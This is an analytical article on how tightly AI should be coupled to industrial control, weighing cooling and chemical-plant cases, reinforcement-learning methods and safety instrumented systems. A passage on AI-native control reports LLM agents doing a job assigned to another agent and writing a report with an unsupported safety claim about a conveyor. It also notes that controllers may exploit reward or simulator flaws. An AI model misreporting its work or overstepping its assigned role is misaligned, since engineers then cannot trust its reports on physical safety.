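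At 13:02, the DCS could have reduced the request to 3.20 metres instead of rejecting it. But a request outside the range may mean that the AI is working from wrong data, and the reduced value would then be wrong too.

The rate limit matters because the PID rule multiplies the error by 50 percentage points per metre. Suddenly raising the target from 3.00 to 3.20 metres would open the valve 10 points at once, while the gradual change adds at most one point a minute through the proportional term. If the DCS had returned the target straight to 3.00 metres when the connection failed, the valve would have closed by 4.5 points.

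Holding the last target is safe for a while, but it can become a poor choice. A reserve for the afternoon peak isn't needed at midnight, so the owner might have the DCS return slowly to 3.00 metres after two hours. The watchdog checks only that the AI's signal arrives on time, so it won't detect when a stuck sensor is causing the AI to choose targets from a false level.

### Google's move from advice to automatic control

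Google's data centres show why a company might move beyond advice. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes a system that recommended how to run the cooling equipment. Engineers at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors. One group of networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Two other groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so that the system could discard recommendations likely to break a limit.

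In tests on a live data centre, cooling energy fell by 40% and PUE overhead (the energy that doesn't reach the computers) fell by 15%. The figures are consistent if cooling made up about three-eighths of the overhead. The published graph shows one typical day, on which PUE fell when staff turned the recommendations on and rose when they turned them off. This is a good way to test the system, but one day is weak evidence of the saving over a year.

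The operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work, and by 2018 the AI was acting on its own. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains that the AI reads the sensors every five minutes, predicts the effects of possible actions and sends its choice from the cloud to the data centre. A person entering these choices by hand could have to enter up to 288 a day.

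The post calls this direct control, but a local control system still checks the AI's choices against its own constraints before carrying them out. Before that, the AI discards actions in which it has low confidence and checks the rest against a list of limits from the operators. If it breaks a safety constraint anyway, the system falls back to a neutral state. Operators can also leave AI mode at any time, and the older rules take over smoothly. The local check can stop a command that was corrupted on its way from the cloud, but neither check helps if the operators forgot the same limit in both lists.

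Gamble and Gao report that the improvement in energy used per unit of cooling grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months. They measure the improvement against performance before AI control, so changes in weather, load or equipment could explain part of it. The figures also don't show how much Google gained by removing the manual step, because the 2016 result compared cooling energy with the recommendations on and off, while the 2018 result compared efficiency with past performance. Google had also kept the autonomous system within a narrower operating range for safety, which reduced the savings somewhat.

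Researchers disagree about what to call these systems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's data-centre cooling as reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its own actions, unless a public primary source shows that the controller wasn't predictive control. Google's own researchers used both terms for one system in *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (Lu, Ryu and colleagues, 2018), which describes a reinforcement learning agent that learned within a few hours to regulate temperature and airflow on a server floor. Either name is reasonable for predictive control that uses a learned model, which supports the argument that a learned optimiser extends an existing practice.

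### Trials in two commercial cooling plants

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) provides a better test. DeepMind and Google worked with Trane Technologies, which supplies building management systems, on two cooling plants. One served several university buildings, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. These plants use chillers, large refrigeration machines that cool water for the buildings, and cooling towers, which release the heat outdoors.

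The AI, called BCOOLER, recommended settings to the plant's existing controls every five minutes. At one site, these included:

- the temperature of the water from each chiller, between 40 and 52°F (about 4 to 11°C)
- the flow of condenser water, which carries heat from the chillers to the towers, between 700 and 5,400 gallons a minute
- the number of cooling towers in use, from one to three.

Some of these settings turn equipment on and off, so BCOOLER did more than adjust targets. The team left the number of running chillers to fixed rules, because a chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours and BCOOLER's model looked only 15 minutes ahead.

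At each step, BCOOLER generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that obeyed 59 constraints on its actions. Ten neural networks then predicted each combination's energy use and its effect on 24 constrained measurements, such as water temperature. The average of the ten predictions is μ, and their standard deviation, σ, indicates how much the networks disagree. For a measurement with upper limit u, BCOOLER kept a combination only if:

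μ + σ ≤ u

If the limit on water temperature is 45°F, a combination with a predicted temperature of 44.2 and a deviation of 0.5 passes, because the sum is 44.7. One with 44.6 and 0.6 fails because the sum is 45.2, even though the prediction is below the limit. From the remaining combinations, BCOOLER usually chose the one with the lowest sum of predicted energy use and its deviation. In 5% of steps, or about 14 times a day, it instead tried a promising combination that the networks disagreed about, to learn from the result.

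The building management system ran its own safety checks and could change an action before passing it to the equipment. BCOOLER had no control until an operator at the site turned a switch. Control went back to Trane's ordinary rules if BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than the tolerated amount or failed to produce an action. DeepMind and Trane could also disconnect BCOOLER by hand. Trane then had to turn the switch again before BCOOLER could resume.

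To measure the savings, the team alternated daily between BCOOLER and Trane's rules for three months at each site. They discarded the first two hours after each change and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. BCOOLER used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives 9% for the university and 13% for the mixed-use complex.

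This design addresses most of the doubts about Google's earlier figures. Trane had also tuned its rules beforehand, so BCOOLER may save more at a plant with average settings. However, the developers ran the trials themselves and tested between seasons rather than over a full year. BCOOLER also did better in cool weather and at low load, when the equipment had spare capacity. The survey describes the evidence as two field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout.

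Some of the savings came from settings that Trane's rules left fixed. BCOOLER often had the cooling towers produce colder water, which took more power there but saved more in the chillers. It also learned to work around a sensor error. One chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, so BCOOLER set the chiller to 47°F to get 45°F in the pipe. That was a good choice if the main sensor was right, but if it was faulty, the real water temperature would have been above the 45°F limit.

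The trials also show how much work a learned optimiser can need. Trane's rules had produced less than a year of data, in which many settings never changed, and early models learned to make predictions without using the settings. The team got better results by training only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although they had about ten times as much from the old rules. A plant may therefore have years of recorded readings that lack what an optimiser needs. Ordinary measures of prediction error were not enough to reveal this fault in a model, so the engineers built tests of whether its predictions responded sensibly to changes, such as running one chiller instead of two. The combined score on these tests became the main factor in deciding whether to install a new model.

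Cooling leaves a fair amount of room for error, since a building warms slowly and Luo and colleagues could tolerate small violations of some limits. A refinery or a water works may have less, so the same safeguards may not be enough there.

### A refrigeration system sold as AI

A more recent industrial example is RtCOP, software that the industrial services company Actemium developed for a maker of frozen french fries. It works without an operator, choosing which compressors, condensers and evaporators to run and adjusting their speeds. Rockwell Automation (2026), whose PlantPAx control system runs the software, reported in a press release that RtCOP raised energy efficiency by 17% and saves an estimated $130,000 a year per site.

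RtCOP probably isn't a learned system. Rockwell Automation's case study *Actemium Optimizes Industrial Refrigeration with AI* describes a program that calculates the coefficient of performance (cooling per unit of electricity) for every possible combination of equipment and picks the best. The company contrasts this with a "black-box approach" and says the control system supports ordinary PLC programming languages. The description doesn't mention training and fits a conventional optimiser, although it doesn't rule out a learned part.

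The two accounts also state the result differently. The case study reports a 20% rise in the coefficient of performance and energy savings of about 17%. These figures agree, because a plant that is 20% more efficient needs 1/1.2, or about 83%, of the energy. The press release reports a 17% rise in efficiency, which would save only about 14.5%. Neither account describes a baseline, a test period or an independent check, so the 17% saving remains a vendor's claim. Even if it is right, it supports automatic optimisation in general more than learned components.

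### Targets that are safe alone but not together

Critics who want AI kept out of the loop point out that setpoints can be dangerous in combination, just as valve openings can, even when each is within its allowed range. Suppose each of three chillers needs at least 600 gallons of condenser water a minute. A total flow of 700 gallons a minute is enough for one chiller, and running three chillers is normal, but running all three at that flow would give each only about 233 gallons a minute.

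The usual reply is to add rules about combinations, such as a minimum flow of 600 gallons for every running chiller. The rules must also cover the order of changes. If the AI requests a third chiller and an increase in flow from 1,200 to 1,800 gallons, and the DCS raises the flow by 100 gallons each minute, the chillers will be short of water for six minutes unless the third one starts after the flow has risen. An owner can also adopt the principle in NAMUR's verification procedure, as Pakala and Diedrich describe it, and reject a multi-part request unless every part is possible. Otherwise, if a pump is stuck, the plant could end up running three chillers with only enough water for two.

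This works if the engineers know which combinations are dangerous. Twelve settings form 66 pairs and 220 groups of three. Most are probably harmless, but the engineers have to find the ones that aren't. Luo and colleagues found that facility managers could easily judge whether a situation was acceptable but struggled to list every constraint in advance. Some of the constraints they wrote conflicted, which left BCOOLER with no permitted action. The team also relaxed several limits after noticing that Trane's rules did things BCOOLER wasn't allowed to do.

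Engineers can easily notice conflicting rules because the AI stops, but they may not notice a missing rule until the AI chooses a combination of targets that the rule should have blocked. Guards that use a process model to predict the effect of a combination can catch some of these cases if the model is accurate. An owner can also start with two or three targets whose interactions the engineers already understand, and accept a smaller saving.

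### Disturbances that are too fast for target changes

Supporters of direct AI control, by contrast, object that an optimiser that acts every five minutes can't respond to a disturbance that causes damage within ten seconds, however good its model is.

For many processes this doesn't matter, because the conventional loop handles fast changes. Suppose the tank has a floor area of 5 square metres and the draw suddenly rises by 2.5 cubic metres an hour. Even if the valve didn't move, the level would fall by only about 4 centimetres in five minutes. The PID loop starts opening the valve within a second or two, long before the AI sets its next target. The chillers in the two trials also had their own controllers to hold the temperatures that BCOOLER set.

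The complaint is stronger when the conventional loop handles disturbances poorly, because a supervisory AI can then only keep the target further from the limit. If disturbances push the tank's level up to 0.2 metres above its target, the highest target that stays below the 3.4-metre alarm is just under 3.2 metres. A controller that halved those swings by moving the valve better would allow a target of almost 3.3 metres. On a tank, the extra 0.1 metres may be worth little. On a distillation column, a similar margin means making the product purer than customers require, which uses more steam every hour. Engineers can often avoid some of that extra steam use by retuning the PID loop or adding a faster conventional one, so that a supervisory AI can set the target closer to the limit.

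## The case for AI that controls equipment directly

The best argument for direct AI control comes from processes where nobody has managed to build conventional control loops that work, so operators move the valves by hand day and night. A supervisory AI can't run these processes because it needs working loops to carry out its targets. If PID and MPC have both failed, the owner has to choose between a learned controller and a person who may be tired, busy with an alarm elsewhere or about to retire.

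A learned controller and a human operator are both harder to check than a PID loop. Unlike the operator, the controller reads all its sensors in every cycle and doesn't get tired on a night shift.

### Processes that defeat conventional control

A PID loop moves one valve to hold one measurement at a target, but some tasks don't have that form. For example, a distillation column might get heat from two sources, free waste heat and steam that the owner pays for. The owner wants to keep the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible. A PID loop needs a target value, so it can't maximize the use of waste heat. Both heat sources also affect the level, so two separate loops would keep disturbing each other.

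Model predictive control (MPC) can balance a steady level against the cost of steam, but how well it does so depends on how accurately its model predicts the column's behaviour. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, lists rapid vaporisation, large changes in raw materials and changes in machinery as conditions that this kind of control handles badly. The company says that when rain suddenly cools the equipment, experienced operators have to halt the automation and change the outputs themselves.

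Yokogawa sells an AI product for these situations, so it has an interest in describing them as common. Academic researchers make the general point too. In *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, Bloor, Mowbray and colleagues (2025) write that traditional methods often face limits with complex, partly random systems. Still, when conventional control is said to have failed at a plant, that only describes what one team tried. A better process model might have succeeded, and an owner should find out how hard the engineers looked for one.

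### Learning by trial on three tanks

Yokogawa's alternative uses reinforcement learning. *Practical Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Complex Robot Systems with High Dimensional States* (Cui, 2017) gives the example of a robot that throws a ball at a target, measures how close the ball lands, adjusts and throws again.

Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control*, tried this on a training rig with three tanks. A pump sends water through a valve into the top tank, and the water runs down through the middle tank into the bottom one. The controller has to keep the bottom tank 30% full. This is hard to do by hand because a valve movement takes a while to affect the bottom tank. The problem has three parts:

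- The *state* is what the controller reads, here the three levels, two flows and the position of the valve.
- The *action* is what it does. Every two seconds, it changes the valve opening by −3, −1, 0, +1 or +3 percentage points.
- The *reward* is a score for the result. If the bottom tank is L percent full, the score is R = 0.1 × (30 − |L − 30|).

The score is 3 at the target, 2 when the tank is 20% or 40% full, and 0 when it is empty. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state. The software looks for the policy with the highest total reward over time, counting later rewards somewhat less:

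r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. The delay makes the later terms important. Closing the valve early brings no immediate reward, but it prevents the bottom tank from overfilling a minute later. The software therefore estimates a *value* for each state, the best total reward expected from that state on.

Each trial started with an empty bottom tank and lasted 200 steps, or 6 minutes and 40 seconds. After 30 trials, which took about four hours, the controller had learned to open the valve fully at the start and begin closing it before the level reached 30%. It settled the level at the target within 82 seconds, while a PID loop took 208 seconds because it overshot.

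Takami and colleagues tested the controllers on real equipment, but the comparison favoured the learned one. They tuned the PID loop by a 1942 method that often leaves some overshoot, so more careful tuning might have narrowed the gap. The learned controller was also less accurate once the level had settled, averaging 31.4% while the PID loop averaged 29.96%, almost exactly on target. The learned controller had no equivalent of the PID loop's integral term.

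The method was also sensitive to a small design choice, how often the controller read the sensors. The successful version read them four times per step. When the controller read them once per step, it never settled reliably, a failure that wastes an afternoon on a training rig. The average level in ten repetitions of that version was 26.6%, with a spread of about 12 points.

### How FKDPP gets by with few trials

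Reinforcement learning software may need millions of trials to learn a computer game. A million trials on the three tanks would take almost 13 years. Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed an algorithm, factorial kernel dynamic policy programming (FKDPP), that needs far fewer. Each part of the name refers to a way of reducing trials or computation.

*Dynamic policy programming* limits how far the policy can change after each round. Cui's method subtracts a penalty that grows with the difference between the old and new policies, measured by a quantity called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. In simplified form, the result is:

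new probability of an action ∝ old probability × exp(η × estimated value)

The constant η sets the size of the change. Suppose the controller starts with a 20% chance of choosing each of its five valve movements, and after one round it estimates that +3 is one unit better than the others. With η = 1, the chance of +3 rises to about 40% and each of the others falls to 15%. If the controller instead chose +3 every time based on that first estimate, one lucky trial could lead to a badly wrong choice. Small changes also keep the next trials close to situations the software already has data about.

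A *kernel* is a formula for how similar two states are. If the controller has learned what happens at a 25% level with the valve 50% open, it can estimate the value of a 26% level with the valve 52% open without trying it. Cui used this combination to teach a robot hand to unscrew a bottle cap. The state had 32 numbers, and the hand could choose among 625 actions.

The *factorial* part addresses the growth in the number of possible actions as valves are added. With five possible movements per valve, four valves have 5⁴ = 625 combinations, and ten valves have almost ten million. *Apparatus, Method, Program, and Recording Medium* (Matsubara, Cui and colleagues, 2021), a patent held by Yokogawa and the Nara institute, describes dividing the work among several learning agents. If each agent controls one valve, ten agents compare only 50 movements in total.

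This division has a drawback, because the best movement for one valve can depend on how the others are about to move. In the patent, an agent can read the other valves' current or recent settings, but it still has to guess their next ones.

Kanokogi, one of the inventors of the FKDPP learning algorithm at Yokogawa, says it learned to run four valves from nine sensor readings in about 30 trials. The trials were on a simulated plant for making vinyl acetate, a chemical used in paints and glues. He told Hydrocarbon Processing's *AI’s use in chemical plant operations* (2022) that the algorithm needs so few trials because it includes the company's knowledge of how to control plants. It may therefore need more on a type of plant that Yokogawa knows less well. The trial count also leaves out the time engineers spend adjusting the algorithm itself, which *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement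 learning for large-scale process control* tries to reduce.

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process*, tested a closely related algorithm on a commercial simulator of the same process. The algorithm performed about as well as an advanced model-based controller without being given a model of the plant. This suggests that learning can save engineers the work of building a process model, but it gives little reason to expect a learned controller to outperform model predictive control (MPC) where a good model exists.

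### What the reward leaves out

A learned controller pursues whatever its reward measures, so the choice of reward matters as much as the algorithm. Matsubara and colleagues give an example for a factory:

reward = 100 × yield − 50 × share of impurities − 10,000 × number of alarms

This formula puts a large penalty on an alarm but doesn't rule it out. If yield is a fraction between 0 and 1, no gain in yield can offset the penalty. If someone enters the yield in tonnes, an extra 100 tonnes offsets one alarm, and the controller may learn to accept the alarm. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) describes hard constraints, which a controller must never break, as still a major challenge for reinforcement learning in process control.

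Early trials can also go badly, so developers have to decide where to run them. Trials on a simulator are harmless, but the controller may learn to exploit errors in the simulation. Using real equipment avoids this problem but risks damaging the equipment. Yokogawa used real equipment to train an AI to control the air conditioning at its own semiconductor plant in Komagane, Japan. Kanokogi reports that the AI experimented on the equipment for one day during a production outage and could run the system after about 20 trials. Use of liquefied petroleum gas then fell by 3.6%. A few bad guesses about humidity were tolerable because nobody was working in the clean room. Yokogawa's next project was a distillation column full of flammable hydrocarbons, where bad guesses could be dangerous, so it trained that controller on a simulator.

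### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

That project is the best-documented case of direct AI control in a chemical plant. ENEOS Materials makes synthetic rubber, and its plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, distills butadiene to purify it as a raw material for the rubber. The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR when the work began in 2020. As in the imagined column, the operators wanted to use two valves to keep the level steady and use as much waste heat as possible, but changes in the weather kept upsetting the balance. Staff say in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* that they had tried and failed to automate the valves with both the DCS and advanced process control.

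Operators therefore adjusted the two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. That is nearly 100 times a day. ENEOS and Yokogawa replaced this work in stages:

1. Engineers built a simulator of the column, and FKDPP learned on it.
2. They checked the controller's choices against past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong, and against live data. They also asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions.
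3. For six months, operators reviewed the valve settings that the AI proposed and entered the ones they accepted into the DCS by hand.
4. The AI then wrote the valve settings itself, within rule-based limits. The plant's existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch the AI off.

The first continuous test ran for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told a conference in 2026 that nobody had to take over and that all the product met its specification.

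A member of the plant's staff recalls several calls from operators asking if they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had never thought of. Nobody took over, so they evidently let it continue each time. That turned out to be the right decision, but an operator can't easily tell whether an unfamiliar move is clever or a mistake.

After a maintenance shutdown, the trial continued for almost another year. Yokogawa and ENEOS then announced that the plant had formally adopted the AI (Yokogawa, 2023). The AI had kept the level under control while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C, and cut steam use by 40% compared with manual control. According to Sakura, it has run for more than four years without a problem caused by the model.

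### How far to trust the 40%

All these figures come from the company that sells the AI or the company that uses it. The article in Control Global, a trade publication, reports a talk at Yokogawa's user conference, and Yokogawa sponsored the coverage. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry subsidised the first project, but the subsidy is not evidence that the ministry checked the results.

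ENEOS has less reason than Yokogawa to exaggerate, and few plants would run a bad controller for four years, so the AI probably does work on this column. The size of the saving is less certain. A footnote to the 2023 announcement defines the baseline as the steam that the plant previously used to maintain the liquid level. If that was only 60% of the steam the column consumed, a 40% saving would cut the total by 24%. The announcement gives neither tonnes of steam nor steam per tonne of butadiene, so a change in output could also have affected the figure. The trial ran through summer and winter, so favourable conditions in a single season can't explain the saving.

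The companies' claims about robustness also call for caution. They said in the 2023 announcement that the same AI model could stay in use after changes to the plant during a maintenance shutdown, which would be good evidence against the worry about drift. But Yokogawa later said that a new version with higher stability went into operation in April 2022, after a shutdown. These may be different shutdowns. If they are the same one, the plant didn't test whether the old model would have worked after the changes.

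The fallback also differs from the one in a cooling plant, where ordinary rules take over when the AI stops. Staff at Yokkaichi said they weren't worried because the plant has safety instrumentation and they could return to normal DCS operation. In normal operation, a person adjusts these two valves every 15 minutes. The longer the AI runs without trouble, the fewer operators will have recent practice adjusting them. ENEOS could keep operators in practice by scheduling regular shifts on manual control, though this would use some extra steam.

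The third stage of the project raises a more basic doubt about the claim that only a machine can respond in time. For six months, people typed in the AI's valve settings and the column ran, so the process was slow enough for advisory AI, at least in ordinary conditions. The claim may hold for a furnace or a compressor, but it has little support at Yokkaichi. There are still good reasons to automate. Direct control relieved the operators of tedious work and let the AI move both valves together at any hour, which staff say a person can't do.

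### Several agents at a Saudi gas plant

In October 2025, Yokogawa and the oil company Aramco reported a larger application at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Raw natural gas there contains acid gases, mainly carbon dioxide and highly toxic hydrogen sulphide. The plant absorbs them in a solution of chemicals called amines, then heats the solution with steam to drive off the gases so that it can reuse the solution.

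Several FKDPP agents now control this unit together. Hydrocarbon Engineering reports that the companies trained them on a simulator, introduced them in three phases, and connected them to the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions still apply. In the first results, the unit used 10% to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, and operators intervened manually much less.

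The three savings may have one cause. If the agents circulate less amine solution, the plant would need less steam to heat it and less power to pump it. Cutting circulation well is valuable, because operators who fear leaving hydrogen sulphide in the gas have good reason to circulate too much. But circulating less also reduces a safety or quality margin, and the announcement doesn't give the purity of the treated gas before and after. It also doesn't give the baseline, which could have been manual control, PID loops or a mixture.

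Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* gives the same figures and attributes them to the two companies, which were still carrying out a detailed evaluation. Until they publish that evaluation, Fadhili shows more clearly that a large operator trusts the method with a hazardous process than how much the method saves.

### Replacing loops that already work

Yokogawa also makes the broader claim that its AI can improve on PID control where PID already works. Yokogawa (2023) found that the AI brought a test furnace to its target temperature in about 10 minutes, compared with about 30 for PID control, and overshot less. The company sells the software for small controllers that can run a cycle every 0.01 seconds. Because these controllers can sit beside the equipment, they avoid the network delay that makes models on remote servers too slow for fast control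 loops.

The furnace's PID loop was tuned automatically, so the test compared a purpose-built learned controller with a loop that no engineer had tuned by hand. An engineer might have recovered part of the 20 minutes with an hour of tuning. The remaining time saved could still be worth a great deal in a factory that heats a furnace several times a day.

Sakura doesn't recommend this use. He said that ENEOS did not want to replace PID or advanced control where they already worked well, and looked for a process that still needed frequent attention from operators. His rule makes sense because replacing a working PID loop means losing a controller whose behaviour an engineer can calculate, and there is no such loss when AI replaces a person who adjusts valves by hand.

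However, the simulator in Yokogawa's standard product, the *AI Control Learning Service*, handles only one input and one output, and PID usually solves such problems without AI. An owner with two interacting valves has to consult the company separately. Yokogawa also states that the service doesn't guarantee the best control model. The company offers a mode in which the AI only writes setpoints for a PID loop, so an owner can buy the same learning method without giving the AI direct control of the equipment.

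### Letting AI write the control program

Some researchers want AI to do more than set targets but don't want it to operate the valves directly. In their paper on "AI-native" control, Liu and colleagues call direct real-time control by AI "fraught with risk". They propose that AI agents (language models that can use software tools) write and install deterministic control programs, which always give the same output for the same inputs. The agents would also read the engineering drawings, test the programs on a simulated plant, monitor them as they run and rewrite them when the task changes. In an older plant, the agents could write code for the existing PLC.

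Their demonstration used coloured lights on a Raspberry Pi in place of machinery, so it couldn't show how such programs behave on real equipment. A follow-up by an overlapping team, *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), shows this with a robot arm, a camera, a conveyor and two sensors that detect passing objects. One agent was responsible for the robot, another for the camera, and a third coordinated them. Together the agents wrote a program that sorted blocks into storage places, and later revised it to sort the blocks by colour or shape, or to pick up only the cubes.

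The programs worked, but the agents made mistakes along the way that would matter in a plant:

- The coordinating agent wrote code for the robot itself, although its instructions gave that job to the robot's agent. It delegated the work only after a reminder.
- When messages from the sensors arrived damaged, the same agent suspected wrong communication settings. Only after an outside request did it inspect the messages and find that its program read five bytes of a six-byte reply.
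- In one version, the program kept checking the sensors while the robot moved. In another, it waited for the robot to finish. The records don't explain the change.
- A report claimed that the program would miss no sensor signals while it analysed a picture, because it had already told the conveyor to stop.

The last mistake is the most serious. The agent confirmed the order of the program's instructions and then made a claim about the physical equipment. A conveyor needs time to stop, so a block can still pass a sensor after the stop command.

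Separate verification tools can catch some of these errors. Liu and colleagues cite LLM4PLC, which uses external verification while a language model generates control code. A prover can establish that the program always sends the stop command when a block reaches the camera. To establish that no block slips past, it also needs the conveyor's stopping time and the length of the sensor signal, which someone has to measure. Neither of the two AI-native papers reports how often the generated programs pass such a check. The first marks every stage as successfully completed without giving the number of attempts, and the second presents its trials as evidence that the approach is feasible.

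For a sorting line, this approach is clearly better than having a language model drive the conveyor from moment to moment, because the rules are easy to state and engineers can read the program before it runs. At Yokkaichi, nobody knew which rules would work. An agent could have written an MPC program for the column in minutes, but the program would still have needed an accurate model of how the column responds to rain and changing feed, and the engineers didn't have one.

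A deterministic program isn't necessarily safe. A neural network whose training has ended can also give the same output every time for the same readings, but it is still hard to check. AI-written code has an advantage only if it is short and clear enough for a person or a prover to examine, and if someone examines it again after every revision. The follow-up allows learned controllers to take part in control if ordinary program logic decides when to accept their output, how long to wait for it and what to do if they fail.

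### Comparing the reported gains

The table lists the gains that companies and researchers report for each degree of coupling.

| Coupling | Process | Reported gain | Compared with | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Evonik's 1-butene column | 6% less steam a day | The period before the dashboard | Evonik |
| Advisory | Google data centre, 2016 | 40% less cooling energy | Recommendations switched off | Google and DeepMind |
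| Supervisory | Google data centres, 2018 | About 30% better cooling efficiency | Performance before AI control | Google and DeepMind |
| Supervisory, with some on/off decisions | Two commercial cooling plants | 9% and 13% less energy | Tuned conventional rules on alternate days | The developers |
| Automatic, type of output not stated | Komagane clean rooms | 3.6% less gas | The previous control strategy | Kanokogi, for Yokogawa |
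| Direct | Three-tank rig | Settles in 82 seconds, not 208 | PID tuned by a standard method | Takami and colleagues |
| Direct | Test furnace | Settles in about 10 minutes, not 30 | Auto-tuned PID | Yokogawa |
| Direct | Yokkaichi column | 40% less steam | Manual valve control | Yokogawa and ENEOS |
| Direct | Fadhili gas plant | 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power | Not stated | Yokogawa and Aramco |

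Savings depend on the baseline, so the difference between the two distillation columns doesn't show that direct control saves almost seven times as much as advice. Suppose a column uses 100 tonnes of steam a day under manual control, 75 with a good MPC program and 60 with a learned controller. The learned controller saves 40% compared with manual control but only 20% compared with MPC. The Evonik and Yokkaichi columns also started from different levels of waste, and nobody has published how far each was from its best possible performance.

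The same effect applies in reverse at Komagane, where engineers had already spent years reducing gas consumption and had run out of small improvements by 2019. A further 3.6% may have been harder to achieve there than 40% at a column where no automatic control had ever worked.

The owners also didn't decide at random how tightly to connect the AI to their equipment. ENEOS chose direct control for a column because conventional loops had failed on it, so any replacement for the manual work would probably have brought larger gains there. The results are also measured in different units. A furnace that reaches its temperature 20 minutes sooner saves time and some fuel, but nobody can convert that into a percentage of steam saved.

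A fair comparison would run the same model on the same equipment, first with a person entering its choices and then with direct control. ENEOS has already done both. If it published the steam use per tonne of butadiene for the six months of manual entry and for a later period of direct control in similar weather, other owners could see how much of the 40% came from the AI's choices and how much from letting it move the valves.

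## Whether an independent safety system is protection enough

The companies behind the AI at Yokkaichi and Fadhili left the plants' existing safety functions in place, and people who favour integration usually point to such safeguards when answering critics. They argue that a separate safety instrumented system (SIS), like the tank's level switch, removes the need to predict what a learned controller will do.

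Engineers can use calculations they already apply to plants without AI to test the argument that an independent safety instrumented system (SIS) is protection enough. The argument holds up well for some hazards, provided the SIS really is independent.

### From the sensor to the final valve

A more dangerous example than the water tank is a closed vessel of flammable gas. A control loop keeps the pressure at 10 bar by adjusting an inlet valve. At 13 bar, a safety function called a trip stops the inflow. The trip has its own pressure sensor, its own *logic solver* (the computer or relays that make the decision) and its own valve on the inlet pipe. If the trip fails, a spring-loaded relief valve opens at 15 bar and sends the gas to a flare.

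A trip may do nothing for years, so it can fail without anyone noticing. Its valve may have rusted in the open position, for example. Technicians find such faults with a *proof test*, in which they simulate high pressure and check that the valve closes. If λ is the number of hidden dangerous faults per hour and T is the number of hours between tests, a fault stays hidden for half of T on average. The probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the trip fails when the vessel needs it, is then:

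PFD ≈ λ·T / 2

If a trip develops a hidden fault about once in 57 years (λ = 0.000002 per hour) and is tested once a year (every 8,760 hours), its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.0088, or about one failure in every 114 demands.

Every part of the trip contributes to this figure. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) uses made-up but realistic rates of 1 fault per million hours for a sensor, 0.1 for a logic solver and 3 for a valve. At these rates, the valve causes almost three-quarters of the failures, so a better logic solver would hardly improve the trip.

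The IEC 61511 standard sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The last column applies when demands are frequent.

| Level | PFD | Dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 to 10 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.1 to 1 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 0.001 to 0.01 |

The vessel's trip just reaches SIL 2, but only because technicians test it every year. Some plants stop for a full test much less often. *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, uses the example of a valve with 0.016 dangerous faults a year. With a full test every four years, its PFD is 0.032. If technicians also close it partway every three months, they find some of the faults early and the PFD falls to 0.015. Even hourly partial tests would leave it at 0.014, because only the full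 test finds the remaining faults.

### Multiplying the layers

*Layers-of-protection analysis* (LOPA) estimates how often an accident will happen despite all the protections. Engineers multiply the number of demands a year by the PFD of each layer. The table does this for the vessel, with a PFD of 0.01 each for the trip and the relief valve.

| Case | Calculation | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|
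| 0.1 demands a year, independent layers | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| 1 demand a year, independent layers | 1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 demands a year, 5% of them from a failed sensor that the trip shares | (0.095 × 0.01 × 0.01) + (0.005 × 1 × 0.01) | about 0.00006 |

In the last case, the control loop and the trip use the same pressure sensor. If it sticks at a low reading, the loop lets in too much gas and the trip never acts, so the trip's PFD for these demands is 1 and only the relief valve is left. This is a *common-cause failure*, one fault that disables several protections. Here it causes only 5% of the demands but 84% of the accidents, and the accident total is about six times higher than with separate sensors.

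A learned controller can therefore make the vessel much more dangerous without damaging the trip, either by causing more demands on the trip or by sharing something with it. LOPA handles the second problem badly. HSL (2016), the laboratory of Britain's safety regulator, warned that the method isn't well suited to complex systems because it requires layers that don't depend on one another. It gave the example of operators, who both run the process and respond when something goes wrong.

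### What an owner may claim for the control system

IEC 61511 also limits how much an owner may rely on the ordinary control system. Ed Marszal, an engineer who has worked on the standard's committees since 1994, explains the limits on the podcast of his consultancy, Kenexis:

- The owner may not assume that the control system causes a dangerous failure less often than 0.00001 times an hour, or about once in 11 years. Most companies round this to 0.1 a year for each control loop.
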